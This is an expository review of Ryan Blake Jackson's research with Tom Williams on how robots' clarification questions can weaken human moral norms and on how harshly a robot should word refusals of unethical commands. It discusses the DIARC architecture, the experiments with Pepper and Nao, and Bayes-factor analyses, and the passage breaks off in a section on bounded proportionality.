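# Ryan Blake Jackson's research on robots' moral influence and its relevance to AI refusals

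## The research programme and its central claim

Ryan Blake Jackson is a computer scientist at Colorado College who works on human-robot interaction, the study of how people respond to robots and how robots should behave around people. Jackson studies whether a robot's words change what people think is morally allowed, and how a robot should turn down an unethical command. Jackson did most of this research from 2018 to 2022, while working with Tom Williams, who directs the MIRRORLab at the Colorado School of Mines. The subject now matters beyond robotics because chatbots built on language models also turn down requests, and their designers have to decide how to word the refusals.

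### Career and public statements

According to *About Blake*, Jackson's personal web page, Jackson earned a bachelor's degree from Colorado College in 2016 and did a master's at Mines on using machine learning to extract supposedly private information from the encrypted traffic between an Amazon Echo speaker and its servers. Jackson then switched to robotics, finished a doctorate under Williams in winter 2021, and taught for three semesters at Harvey Mudd College, including a course on robot ethics. Since autumn 2023 Jackson has been an assistant professor at Colorado College.

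Jackson's doctoral dissertation, *Agency and Influence* (2022), collects the main studies. It opens with a theory of what makes a robot a social agent. Two chapters then cover clarification requests, the questions a robot asks to find out which of several things a speaker meant, and two more cover refusals. Another chapter, part of a cross-cultural study, examines how a female-presenting robot should respond to sexist abuse. Giving reasons in reply made the robot more credible than refusing to engage.

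The last research chapter describes how Jackson and colleagues connected DIARC, a robot software architecture, to a planner that checks each step of a task against moral norms (shared rules about what is morally allowed). To report who is in a room, their robot must first make a noise to get people's attention and then take a picture. In a washroom, the planner found no acceptable plan because a norm forbade photographs there, and its output identified the conflict. A later system could turn that output into a refusal that gives the reason, but the team left this to future work. Their robot only planned its actions, using sensor data recorded beforehand. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation* (2022) continued the research on how to word such replies. It concerns how a robot might balance the moral good a reprimand does against the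 offence it gives.

Jackson's published remarks on language models are about accuracy and social effects, and do not address refusals. In comments to the college magazine, reported by Fennell (2023) in *AI Discussion Remains in Full Force at Colorado College*, Jackson warned against using ChatGPT like a search engine, because "statistically likely language is not the same as factually likely content." The examples were a chatbot that insisted no country's name begins with V and citations to academic papers that do not exist, which are more harmful because they are harder to spot. Those remarks are three years old and describe much weaker systems than today's. Jackson's distinction between kinds of AI remains more relevant. Jackson fully supported students' use of "asocial and non-linguistic" models, such as one that sorts stars from galaxies, and regarded large language models as riskier.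 The robotics papers make much the same distinction, since they also attribute a machine's influence over people to its use of language and its social standing.

A recent student project gives a modest reason for caution about how much a robot's wording matters. Owen McGann and Yousef Sengal, two undergraduates who worked with Jackson in summer 2025, ran an online experiment in which a robot either introduced itself or was introduced by a human, in either personal or impersonal terms. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness, likability, human-likeness and moral status. According to Colorado College's *Computer Science Majors Prepare to Publish Human-Robot Interaction Research*, from January 2026, the ratings differed very little between conditions. The team took this as good news for designers, since findings about introductions by humans should then carry over to robots that introduce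 themselves. However, the college's article doesn't give the number of participants, and the team was still finishing the paper, so the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

### The argument for moral influence

Jackson and Williams's central claim is that a robot can weaken a moral norm among the people around it, much as a person could, by breaking that norm or merely seeming willing to. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) states the reasoning most concisely.

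Jackson and his colleagues start from the premise that people's moral norms are malleable. They cite Gino's work in behavioural ethics and Verbeek's thesis that the technologies people routinely use also help to shape norms. When they wrote, experiments already supported the claim that individual moral judgement is malleable. Verbeek's thesis is philosophical and much broader, and it gives no estimate of how much any particular device can influence a person.

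The next premise is that people treat talking robots as social and moral agents, and the evidence for this was fairly good. People apply politeness norms to computers, behave socially even towards Roomba vacuum cleaners, and expect a robot that talks to be more aware of social customs than a mute one. They also blame robots for wrongdoing. The conclusion relies on this resembling how people treat each other, but the resemblance is only partial. Jackson cites research in which people expected a robot, more strongly than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed the robot more if it did not.

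Jackson and Williams then point to earlier experiments on robot protest and persuasion, in which robots had some measurable influence on people. Their conclusion goes beyond this evidence, which they acknowledge by writing in the 2020 paper that they "believe" a robot's violation, or its implied willingness to commit one, can have "much the same impact on the human moral ecosystem" as a human's.

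By then, Jackson and Williams had evidence for part of that belief. In their clarification experiments, participants judged a forbidden act more permissible after a robot asked a question that seemed to condone it. This is norm weakening in a narrow sense, a rise in permissibility ratings within one setting. The comparison with a person was still conjecture. In *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, a 2019 workshop paper, they state that they had collected no data on whether a human who behaved the same way would have more or less influence. The idea that robots influence morality more profoundly than other technologies do was also conjecture, since the experiments did not compare robots with other machines.

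The evidence on blame also doesn't show that robots can weaken a norm. Someone who blames a robot for condoning damage is holding the robot to the norm, and may come away holding the norm more firmly. The norm would weaken only if people took the robot's conduct as some guide to what their group accepts. To fill this gap, Jackson and Williams point to research in which people granted robots in-group status, and to a worry that soldiers might put a replaceable robot's safety ahead of the mission. Both make influence more plausible, but I would expect plenty of people to feel attached to a robot without deferring to it on moral questions.

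### Implicature

A robot can seem to condone something without saying so through implicature, which is what an utterance suggests beyond its literal meaning. If someone asks whether a new colleague is any good and the manager answers "Well, always on time," the manager has conveyed a low opinion without stating it. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such cases by proposing that listeners assume speakers are cooperating. Listeners expect a remark to be relevant and as informative as the conversation requires, and they infer whatever meaning would satisfy those expectations.

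Jackson and Williams give the example of a robot that is told to "break her phone" when "her" could refer to either of two women. The robot asks whether to break Shauna's phone or Leah's. The question doesn't literally commit the robot to breaking either phone, but it would be pointless if the robot were going to refuse either way, so a listener concludes that the robot is willing to break one of them. That conclusion may be false, because in the systems Jackson and Williams describe, the software generates the question as soon as it detects the ambiguity, before any moral reasoning takes place.

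### Face and the theory of social agency

The other idea that the programme borrows from the study of language is face, which comes from Brown and Levinson's politeness theory. Face is the public self-image that people want to protect. Positive face is the wish to be approved of, so "this report is careless" threatens the positive face of whoever wrote it. Negative face is the wish to be free from imposition, and "could you drive me to the airport?" threatens that. Face threat is the degree of damage an utterance does to either wish. Brown and Levinson wrote the weight of a face-threatening act as a sum:

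W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

D is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how much the act imposes in that culture and situation. Asking a close friend for a lift at noon scores low on all three, while asking one's boss for a lift at four in the morning scores high. These quantities have no agreed units, so the formula shows the direction of each factor's effect but cannot be used for measurement.

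In *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, Jackson and Williams (2021) use the concept of face to define "social agent", a term their field had been using loosely. They found "social agent" or "social agency" in at least 45 papers at a single conference series between 2011 and 2020, often with no definition. They define a social agent as an agent capable of social action, and a social action as one that threatens or affirms the face of the person it addresses.

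Jackson and Williams adopt three conditions for being an "agent" from the philosophers Floridi and Sanders. Interactivity means that the thing and its environment can act on each other. Autonomy means that it can change its state without an interaction directly causing the change. Adaptability means that interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, as when it learns. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of facts about it that an observer considers. A user sees a robot's movements and hears its speech. A developer also knows its algorithms, and at that level most robots do not count as agents, because what looked like learning is fixed rules updating stored data. Jackson and Williams apply this reasoning to deep neural networks as well.

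One could object that people also lose their agency if the observer knows enough physics. Jackson and Williams answer that a level at which nothing is an agent is not useful for discussing agency. This practical answer leaves open why a programmer's knowledge should disqualify a robot as an agent when a neuroscientist's knowledge would not disqualify a person. The question hardly matters for the experiments, because their participants encountered robots at the user's level.

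The theory can be applied to a single request by SnackBot, a humanlike robot that delivered snacks to people over several months and asked them to move out of its way. Suppose it says "Excuse me, could you let me through?" To the person in the corridor, it is interactive because it has responded to an obstruction and its words make the person step aside. It is autonomous because it was already on its way without any prompting from that person. Adaptability is harder to see in one meeting, since the person would need some sign that past encounters had changed the robot's behaviour. Jackson and Williams nonetheless count SnackBot as a social agent at the user's level, while they exclude some simpler robots that gave no indication of adapting. The request is a social action because it slightly threatens negative face by taking a few seconds of a stranger's time.

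The conclusion about SnackBot's agency is different at the developer's level. A human operator chose the robot's destinations and selected its lines from prepared scripts, so the robot alone was not an agent, though the robot and the operator together might be one.

SnackBot's request has almost no moral content, and cases like this are the reason to separate social agency from moral agency, the capacity to do good or harm. A self-driving car can injure people, and the public expects it to make moral choices, but it does almost nothing that affects anyone's face. (Its turn signal communicates, but the car would signal even on an empty road.) Jackson and Williams put Kismet at the other extreme. This expressive robot from MIT could look pleased or disgusted when someone came in but could do very little else. Kismet is a less convincing example than the car, because a look of disgust can hurt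 someone, which is a small harm. If so, any machine that can threaten face has at least a little moral agency, and moral agency is easier to find without social agency than the reverse.

The distinction between social and moral agency is useful in practice because social skill and moral reasoning tend to develop together in children but need not in robots. People who hear a robot speak fluently may assume it has a moral competence that nobody built into it. Jackson and Williams believe that when a robot has both kinds of agency, the combination gives it its unusual influence over norms.

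The definition does not require a body, and Jackson and Williams deliberately include purely digital agents and neural dialogue systems that may not represent goals or beliefs explicitly. In 2020, they argued more narrowly that the stakes were higher for robots than for other artificial agents, partly because robots can also act on the physical world. A chatbot can therefore fit the theory even if not everything they claimed about robots applies to it.

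The theory was also largely untested when Jackson finished the doctorate. Jackson proposed giving people different amounts of information about how a robot works, to see whether they would judge its social agency differently, and varying how much a robot threatens or affirms face. The theory doesn't settle whether social agency makes a robot more or less persuasive. It might make the robot more persuasive if people trust humanlike machines, or less persuasive if they resist whatever threatens their face. This gap is awkward because much of the central argument rests on social agency as a source of influence.

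### The Bayes factor

Jackson mostly reports experimental evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For example, a fair coin has about a 4.4% chance of landing heads exactly eight times in ten tosses, while a coin biased to land heads 80% of the time has about a 30.2% chance. If a coin does land heads eight times in ten, the Bayes factor in favour of bias is the ratio of these two probabilities, about 6.9. Someone who initially thought the bias ten times less likely than fairness should still lean slightly towards fairness after seeing this result.

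Jackson prefers this method to the more common p-value partly because it can also provide evidence that there is no effect. A factor of one tenth means the data are ten times more probable if there is no effect than if there is one. The dissertation follows a convention that calls a factor above 100 "decisive". A Bayes factor depends on which effect sizes the researchers treated as plausible beforehand, and it measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not the size of the effect. For example, a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time will produce an enormous Bayes factor even though the coin is only slightly biased.

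## How a robot's question can weaken a moral norm

In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Jackson and Williams give the example of a person who tells a robot, "I'd like you to punch Sean." The robot knows two people named Sean, so it asks whether it should punch Sean McColl or Sean Bailey. It may have a rule against hitting people, but its software has not yet checked the command against that rule.

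The fault lies in the order of the software's steps. In DIARC, one component turns speech into text, another turns the text into a logical formula, and a third infers what the speaker intends, so that "Can you get the ball?" counts as a request rather than a question about ability. The next component matches each phrase, such as "Sean" or "the box", to a particular person or thing. If it finds a single match, the command goes to the goal manager, which checks it against a list of forbidden actions and states. If it found several matches, the older software immediately asked "which one?", and the goal manager received the command only after the person had answered.

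This was a sensible design for the tasks that roboticists had in mind, since asking which cup someone wants is less trouble than fetching the wrong one. As far as Jackson and Williams knew, DIARC was the only robot architecture with both moral reasoning and clarification requests. A robot without moral reasoning would ask the same question about Sean, but the listener would be right to think that robot willing to obey.

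### Why a later refusal may not undo the question

Grice divides the cooperation that listeners expect into more specific maxims. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant", and the maxim of quantity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Jackson and Williams apply both maxims to questions. If a robot would refuse to punch either Sean, then asking which one is meant is irrelevant to its next step and requests more information than it needs. A listener who assumes the robot is cooperative therefore infers that it would punch at least one of them.

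Suppose the person answers "Sean Bailey" and the robot then refuses. The robot's question implied that it would punch either Bailey or McColl, and the refusal rules out only Bailey. Speakers can cancel an implicature by disowning the implication itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of adding "I do not mean to imply" that it holds. The robot would therefore have to make clear that it won't punch anyone, and if it can do that, it had no reason to ask which man the person meant.

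The argument is weaker when the robot gives a general reason for refusing. In another version of the example, the robot asks whether "the student" means Alice or Bob, and then replies, "I cannot punch Alice because it is forbidden." Many listeners would take "it" to mean punching people, and would conclude that the robot won't punch Bob either. Jackson and Williams maintain that the robot still implies it would be willing to punch Bob. Their clarification experiments all ended the dialogue before the refusal, so this claim rests only on the linguistic argument.

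### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

The earliest evidence came from Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*. They asked 47 online participants to imagine a robot that had some basic ethical training and two computers in front of it, both important laboratory equipment. Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask which one, and rated the permissibility again.

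The average rating rose from 2.4 to 3.8. Participants' estimates of what the robot would consider permissible rose from 3.1 to 4.6, and their confidence that it would obey rose from 4.1 to 5.2. All three Bayes factors were above 1,000. The average rating of the act was still slightly on the impermissible side. The ratings also became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from about 1.8 to 2.4, which suggests that some people changed their minds a lot and others hardly at all.

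Everyone read the same exchange, so participants may simply have guessed that repeated questions called for different answers. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, therefore added a control group. Of 60 new participants, 31 read the "destroy" exchange and 29 read one in which the person asked the robot to inspect the computer and the robot asked which computer. Ratings rose more in the "destroy" group, both for what participants thought the robot's view was (Bayes factor 9,397.6) and for their own view (Bayes factor 106.8).

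The 2019 experiment repeated this comparison with videos of a real robot. Participants first read that robots should behave ethically and should not, for example, deliberately damage property. Jackson and Williams included this reminder because the first questionnaire would make participants think about morality before the second video, and they wanted participants to be thinking about it from the start.

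A fifteen-second video then showed a person asking Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, whether Dan's experiment was still running. Pepper replied that it had been running all night and gestured towards one of two computers, which showed that the machines mattered. Participants rated whether Pepper would think it permissible to knock over one of the computers, and whether they thought it permissible for Pepper to do so. In the next video, one group saw the person ask Pepper to "inspect" the computer, and the other saw the person ask it to "knock over" the computer. In both versions, Pepper asked whether the person meant the computer on the left or the one on the right. Participants then gave both ratings again. After excluding two people who could not identify the robot they had just watched, Jackson and Williams had 58 participants, 29 in each group.

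Before the second video, participants thought the act clearly impermissible. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value given the data and the prior assumptions, was 1.8 to 2.6 for their own view and 2.4 to 3.4 for the robot's supposed view. The "knock over" video then raised both ratings by more than the "inspect" video did:

| | Robot's supposed view | Participants' own view |
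|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor | 331.1 | 309.6 |
| Difference between groups, in standard deviations | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 95% credible interval | 0.45 to 1.61 | 0.49 to 1.60 |

If the changes in rating follow a bell curve, a difference this large means that the average person in the "knock over" group moved further towards "permissible" than about 85% of the control group. The intervals are wide, however, and the true effect could be half as large. A second analysis, which compared the final ratings after adjusting for the initial ones, supported the same conclusion. The data were more probable if the video affected the final ratings than if only the initial ratings did, by a factor of 16,511 for the view participants attributed to the robot and 3,737 for their own.

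Jackson and Williams also tested how well the new data matched the results of the controlled text study. A standard Bayesian test starts from a broad range of possible effects centred on zero. Their replication analysis started instead from the effect sizes that were plausible given the text study, and measured how much better they fitted the new data than a prediction of no effect. The Bayes factors were 1,773.8 for the robot's supposed view and 2,103.5 for participants' own. These are higher than the Bayes factors from the standard test because the prediction based on the text study was more precise and turned out to be accurate.

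The two studies differed in more than their medium. Readers imagined giving the command themselves to a robot they knew nothing about, whereas viewers watched someone else give it to a robot that seemed to be a familiar colleague. The act also became milder, from destroying a computer to knocking one over. Even so, the data were about 3.3 times more probable if the "destroy" readers and the "knock over" viewers reacted alike than if they reacted differently. Jackson and Williams suggest that bystanders may be as susceptible to a robot's influence as the people talking to it. A factor of 3.3 is weak evidence for that, especially because several things changed at once and their effects could have offset each other.

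### The clarification algorithm

Jackson and Williams's solution is to check every reading of a command before the robot says anything. Jackson and Williams published the full version in a journal in 2022. The algorithm runs whenever a phrase has more than one possible referent. Its input is the speaker and a set of readings, I. For "Could you please point to the box?", the software extracts the action did(self, pointTo(X)) and fills in X with each box it knows about, which gives one reading per box. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

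```
start with three empty lists: A, Ã and R
for each reading i in I:
    copy the robot's model of the world
    simulate i in the copy
    if nothing goes wrong, add i to A
    otherwise, add i to Ã and the reasons to R
if A is empty:        explain why each reading in Ã is ruled out
if A has one reading: state the assumption and start on it
if A has several:     ask which of the readings in A is meant
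```

The copy lets the goal manager test an interpretation of the request without moving the robot. In the copy, it searches for an action or sequence of actions that would achieve what the speaker asked for. It rejects any action that is on the forbidden list or leads to a forbidden state, and it checks that the action's preconditions hold, such as the robot knowing how to do it. If an action passes, the simulation assumes the action will succeed. The simulation does not model physics, so it cannot predict, for example, that the robot will fall over on the way.

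Jackson and Williams demonstrated the algorithm on a simulated robot that could see a mug, two notebooks (one red, one green) and two vases (one plastic, one fragile). They gave it rules against destroying anything and against getting the fragile vase. When the person says "Get the notebook", the rules permit both readings, so the robot asks whether the person wants the green one or the red one. The rules permit neither reading of "Destroy the notebook". The older software would have asked which notebook to destroy, but the new one replies that it cannot destroy the green notebook "because destroy is forbidden action", repeats this for the red notebook, and waits. When the person says "Get the vase", the rules permit getting only the plastic one. The robot says, "I am assuming you want me to get the plastic vase," adds that it cannot get the fragile one, and sets off.

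The robot acts on its assumption without waiting for confirmation because Jackson and Williams wanted to avoid slowing down people who mean well. A malicious speaker gains nothing from this, since the robot has already checked the reading it adopts. The robot can still do the wrong thing, for instance if the person wanted a third vase that it couldn't see, so Jackson and Williams suggest asking for confirmation where mistakes would be serious. The assumption also looks less reasonable if dozens of readings are forbidden and only one is allowed, but the algorithm treats that case the same way. It also can't handle "Take the thing to the place", which might have thousands of readings. The algorithm covers only ambiguity about what a phrase refers to, so it can't correct a speech recogniser that transcribes "brake" as "break".

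Ã also mixes readings that are morally wrong with readings that are merely impossible. A robot that declined to steal a cash box only because the box was too heavy would repeat the original fault by seeming willing to steal a lighter one. The simulation checks for forbidden actions, but the published pseudocode pairs each rejected reading with one reason and has no rule for choosing between a moral reason and a practical one.

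More recent research from Williams's laboratory suggests that a robot refusing an immoral request should always give the moral reason. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues showed 97 people videos in which someone asked a small robot to do things like throw hot coffee at a sleeping person. Each participant saw three such requests and chose the best of four refusals each time. Of the 291 choices, 132 were for the refusal that gave only the moral reason, 126 for the one that gave both the moral reason and the robot's physical limits, 13 for the one that gave only the physical limits, and 20 for the one that gave no reason. Hanson and colleagues measured which refusals people preferred, not whether a purely practical excuse made the robot seem willing, but designers lose little by following these preferences.

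### The cash box test

To test the algorithm on people, Jackson and Williams showed each of 80 online participants one of two videos. In both, a man or woman arrives at the office, learns from Pepper that nobody else is in, decides that working alone deserves a bonus, and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In the control video, Pepper asks whether to steal the green cash box or the red one, as the older software would. In the other, Pepper gives the new algorithm's reply that it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden.

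Participants who saw the new reply thought the robot was more intelligent (Bayes factor 797.6) and its response more appropriate (7,691.4). They were also less likely to think the robot would consider it permissible to comply (12,924.4, the largest Bayes factor in the study). This last result is probably the least informative, because the robot had just told these participants that stealing was forbidden.

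The Bayes factor for participants' own view of whether the robot could permissibly comply was 18.7. This is the result that bears on norm weakening, and it is much weaker than the others. Jackson and Williams used one-sided tests, which consider only effects in the predicted direction and can give up to twice the Bayes factor of the two-sided tests they used in 2019. The two-sided equivalent would be a little over 9. That is still reasonable evidence that the robot's reply affected people's judgements, but it is much weaker than the 309.6 from the earlier experiment.

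### Other explanations

One problem with the 2019 experiment is that the two groups heard different requests as well as different questions. One group watched a person ask a robot to knock over a computer, and the other did not. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the request alone could have raised the ratings, or that participants could have grown used to the idea of knocking over a computer after hearing it repeatedly. In the dissertation, Jackson adds that the person in the video was polite and otherwise reasonable, so viewers may have trusted that there was a good reason for the request.

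Their main reply is that participants firmly rejected knocking over a computer at the start. But participants gave those first ratings before anyone had made the request, so the ratings cannot show whether the request or the robot's question changed their minds. The request may also have changed what participants thought they were rating. At first they were judging a robot that knocks over a computer unprompted, and afterwards one that does so on the instructions of someone who works there. They could have found the act easier to excuse when the robot was following instructions, without caring any less about the equipment.

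The cash box study avoids this problem because the request was the same in both videos and only the robot's reply differed. But participants gave no ratings before the reply, so we can't tell which reply changed their views. Suppose people who heard only the request would rate compliance at 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the question raised that to 30 and the refusal left it at 20, the question weakened the norm. If the question left it at 20 and the refusal lowered it to 10, the refusal strengthened the norm and the question had no effect. The gap is 10 points in both cases. Jackson and Williams allow for both possibilities when they conclude that their algorithm reinforced the norm "or at least avoided weakening" it.

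The control video also ended with the robot's question. In a real conversation, the person would have named a box and the older software would then have refused. Jackson and Williams added this caveat to the journal version. They doubt that the refusal would remove the whole difference, since the person would still have been briefly misled. They also point out that the new algorithm reaches a refusal in fewer steps. Both points may be right, but they don't show how much of the effect on people's own judgements would remain after they heard the robot refuse.

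Together, the experiments make it likely that the robot's reply has some influence on these ratings. But the person's request may have caused most of the rise in 2019, and the refusal most of the difference in 2022. Jackson and Williams found elsewhere that the wording of a refusal did not change permissibility ratings, but that result compares one refusal with another, so it cannot show whether refusing has an effect. Jackson suggests collecting the first ratings after the human's request and just before the robot's question, which would rule out the request as an explanation. Adding a group that hears the request and no reply would also control for repeated exposure, and would show whether the question raises ratings or the refusal lowers them.

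Even a clean result of that kind might not mean that anyone's morals have changed. Someone who hears a robot calmly ask "left or right?" could conclude that these particular computers aren't important and still believe that it is wrong to damage important equipment. Jackson and Williams raise this possibility themselves, and add that people might assume the robot's creator had a good reason for letting it knock over computers. Similarly, a viewer of the cash box story might decide that the person owns the business and is joking about the bonus. In each case, the robot's question misleads people about the facts, which could still cause harm, but it doesn't weaken the norm.

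Jackson and Williams are usually careful on this point, writing that the robot weakened people's application of a norm "within the current context", which is compatible with a change in factual beliefs. Their broader claims about robots reshaping a community's morality need evidence that the norm itself weakened. They propose interviewing participants in person, with the robot in the room, to find out what people infer. A simpler start would be to ask viewers how valuable they think the computers are, and whether a person in a different laboratory would be right to knock one over. If the robot's question has weakened the norm itself, answers about the other laboratory should change as well.

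## How harshly a robot should refuse

A robot that has decided not to obey a command still has to word its reply. A very gentle refusal might sound like consent, and a very stern one might insult someone who meant no harm. Jackson and Williams's main proposal is proportionality, meaning that the face threat of a refusal should match the severity of the wrong requested.

### When a robot should say no

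*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021), which Jackson co-wrote, treats refusal as an ordinary part of working together. It lists five conditions a command should meet before a robot accepts it. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. Its role must oblige it to obey this person, and the task must not violate a norm. A robot that checked only the first three might leave the common area of a care home to follow one resident. It might also tear a plank off a neighbour's fence if a contractor asked for one more.

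In one demonstration, a small robot standing on a desk is told to walk forward. It replies that there is no support ahead, and when the person repeats the command, it objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person promises to catch it, and it walks. The refusal was useful because it told the person what the robot needed to walk safely. A moral refusal usually leaves less to negotiate and is more likely to offend. It threatens the person's positive face by disapproving of what they want, and their negative face by getting in the way of it.

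Briggs and colleagues expect people to think less of a robot whose refusal is too harsh or too mild. An overly harsh refusal will seem rude even though the robot is upholding a norm, while an overly mild one may suggest that the robot approves of the wrong it is declining to commit.

### The hint and the wallet

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested the proposal on 58 online participants. An introductory video showed Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. In later videos, one student left to take a phone call, and the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there was money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper's mild reply was "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?" Its harsh reply was "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" The replies to the hint request followed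 the same pattern.

Every participant saw all four combinations and rated each reply's harshness on a scale from "not enough" to "too much". The table shows how they judged each reply, with the Bayes factor for that judgement.

| | Mild question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a hint | About right (1.43) | Too harsh (88,850) |
| Asked to look in the wallet | Not harsh enough (2.65) | About right (2.96) |

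All four judgements fit the proportionality hypothesis, but only one has strong evidence behind it. The study showed that a robot can be too harsh about a small wrong. It only suggests that a robot can be too soft about a larger one, because the Bayes factors for that were below 3, which researchers often treat as inconclusive.

The likeability ratings were similarly lopsided. Rebuking the student who wanted a hint made Pepper less likeable than at the start (Bayes factor 96.4), but no other combination of request and reply had a clear effect. If likeability depended on a proportionate reply, the mild reply to the wallet request should have made Pepper less likeable too. The ratings fit a simpler rule, "be mild", at least as well, and Jackson and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of mildness.

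The politeness ratings gave more support to the idea that the mild reply was too soft. After Pepper answered the wallet request with a question, participants rated its politeness at 66.6 on a scale where 50 was ideal. But they had already rated it at almost 60 before anyone made an improper request, and they had also found Pepper too direct. Pepper's ordinary manner may have been slightly off, or participants may have understood the scales in different ways.

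The wording of the refusal did not change how permissible participants thought it would be for Pepper to comply, which is the most important result for the wider research programme. Jackson and colleagues had predicted that harsher replies would make compliance seem less permissible, but the data were about five times more probable if permissibility ratings depended on the request alone than if they also depended on the wording. The researchers think this is because neither reply implied that Pepper was willing to obey, whereas the questions in the clarification experiments did.

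That explanation is plausible, though "Are you sure?" could also suggest that a firm "yes" would settle the matter. People who rated the same request twice may instead have repeated their first answer. Either way, the study doesn't show that refusals strengthen norms, since it had no group in which Pepper obeyed or said nothing.

The result also weakens the moral case for harshness. A column in *Communications of the ACM* on the ethics of talking robots warns that people may take a robot's weak response to sexism as tacit approval. If mild refusals had that effect, a robot might have a duty to be stern even when people didn't welcome it. The mild reply did not have that effect in the Battleship study, so the main remaining argument for the rebuke was that some people thought it suited the offence.

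### Harshness and gender

Pepper has a narrow waist and a skirt-like lower half, and Jackson came to think that its feminine appearance might have affected the ratings. In *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) therefore repeated the Battleship experiment with Nao, a smaller robot with a less obviously gendered body. They called it Bob or Alice and gave it a matching voice, with blue or pink subtitles. They also varied whether a man or a woman made the request. Their analysis of 118 participants' answers had five factors: which of the two requests was made, which of the two replies the robot gave, and the genders of the robot, the requester and the participant.

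The study replicated the harshness result, this time clearly in both directions. Participants found the rebuke too harsh for the hint and the question not harsh enough for the wallet, each with a p-value below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.) The average rating was about 0.47 standard deviations above the ideal for the rebuke and about 0.59 below it for the question, so being too soft was at least as large an error as being too harsh. That makes the earlier advice to err towards mildness less convincing if the aim is a reply people find fitting. The study did not measure permissibility, so it could not test the earlier finding on norms.

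The results on gender are much less certain. After a rebuke, men seemed to like the male robot more and the female robot less. Both men and women thought the robot was too polite when it refused the man, and they tended to see a robot of their own gender as less harsh. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people may accept refusals more readily from a male robot, and may find it more acceptable to refuse a man.

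A five-factor analysis tests 31 effects for each kind of rating, counting every combination of factors. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance would make one or two of those effects look significant, and the study had four kinds of rating. The three gender factors split the participants into eight groups of about 15 people. Several of the interactions disappeared when the researchers compared specific pairs of conditions, including the one about men's liking for male and female robots. Jackson and colleagues had also predicted that refusing a man would make the robot less popular, but found roughly the opposite.

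The study also used only one man and one woman to play the two students, so an apparent effect of the student's gender could come from other differences between those two actors. A replication would need several actors of each gender.

Even if the gender effect were reliable, designers would still have to decide whether to accommodate it. Hanson and colleagues point out that closely following people's expectations about polite refusals may reinforce sexist stereotypes. If users dislike firmness in a female-voiced robot, making it meeker would raise its ratings by giving in to their prejudice.

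### The difficulty of calculating proportionality

A robot that adjusts its own tone needs some way to work out how harsh to be. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, propose a deliberately simple formula in order to show what it leaves out. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a reply is:

U = Σ (|S − Bᵢ| − |S − C|) − Σ (Iᵢ × F)

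S is how serious the wrong really is, Bᵢ is how serious listener i thought it was, and C is how serious the reply makes it sound. The first sum therefore rewards a reply for correcting listeners' beliefs. F is the reply's face threat to the wrongdoer, and Iᵢ is how much the wrongdoer cares about looking good in front of listener i. The wrongdoer counts as one of the listeners.

Suppose a wrong has a severity of 8, the wrongdoer thinks it is a 4, and a listening colleague thinks it is a 7. A stern reply conveys a severity of 8 and has a face threat of 3, while a mild one conveys a severity of 5 and has a face threat of 1. If Iᵢ is 1 for both listeners, the stern reply scores 5 − 6 = −1 and the mild reply scores −1 − 2 = −3, so the robot should be stern. If the colleague is the wrongdoer's boss and Iᵢ is 3 for the boss, the stern reply scores −7 and the mild reply scores −5, so the robot should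 be mild.

Doubling the numbers used for face threat would reverse the original answer in the same way. Severity and face threat have no common unit, so the programmer's choice of scale can determine how harshly the robot refuses.

Wen and Williams raise other difficulties. Adding ten listeners to an audience of two increases embarrassment more than adding ten to an audience of 102. A victim may be glad that the robot spoke up, or may resent losing the chance to respond themselves. Some embarrassment might help the wrongdoer learn, but a robot that gave this benefit too much weight could start looking for people to shame in public.

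The robot also has to judge how much the person is to blame. Briggs and colleagues recommend a psychological theory by Malle and others, in which blame depends on whether someone caused the harm, whether they meant to, and how good their reasons were. A student who wants Pepper to open a wallet to find its owner's name deserves less blame than one who wants the cash. If the robot can't tell the student's motive, Briggs and colleagues say it should soften its reply or ask.

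They also sketch an experiment with 72 combinations of conditions, which would vary the robot's rank, the rank of any observer, and whether the participant gives the command or watches. Both Battleship studies covered only the simplest case, in which strangers watched a video of somebody else being refused.

### Bounded proportionality

Williams's laboratory later studied which kinds of polite wording suit a robot. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) had 31 students at an engineering university play Riley, who is building a circuit with a robot and a teammate called Sam. While Sam is out of the room, Riley makes one of four requests of the robot. In decreasing order of intended severity, the requests are to tamper with or reveal Sam's pay code, to help cheat on the task, to agree that Sam is incompetent, and to play a harmless prank. The robot gives one of four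 replies based on Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies, and each student experienced all 16 combinations of request and reply.

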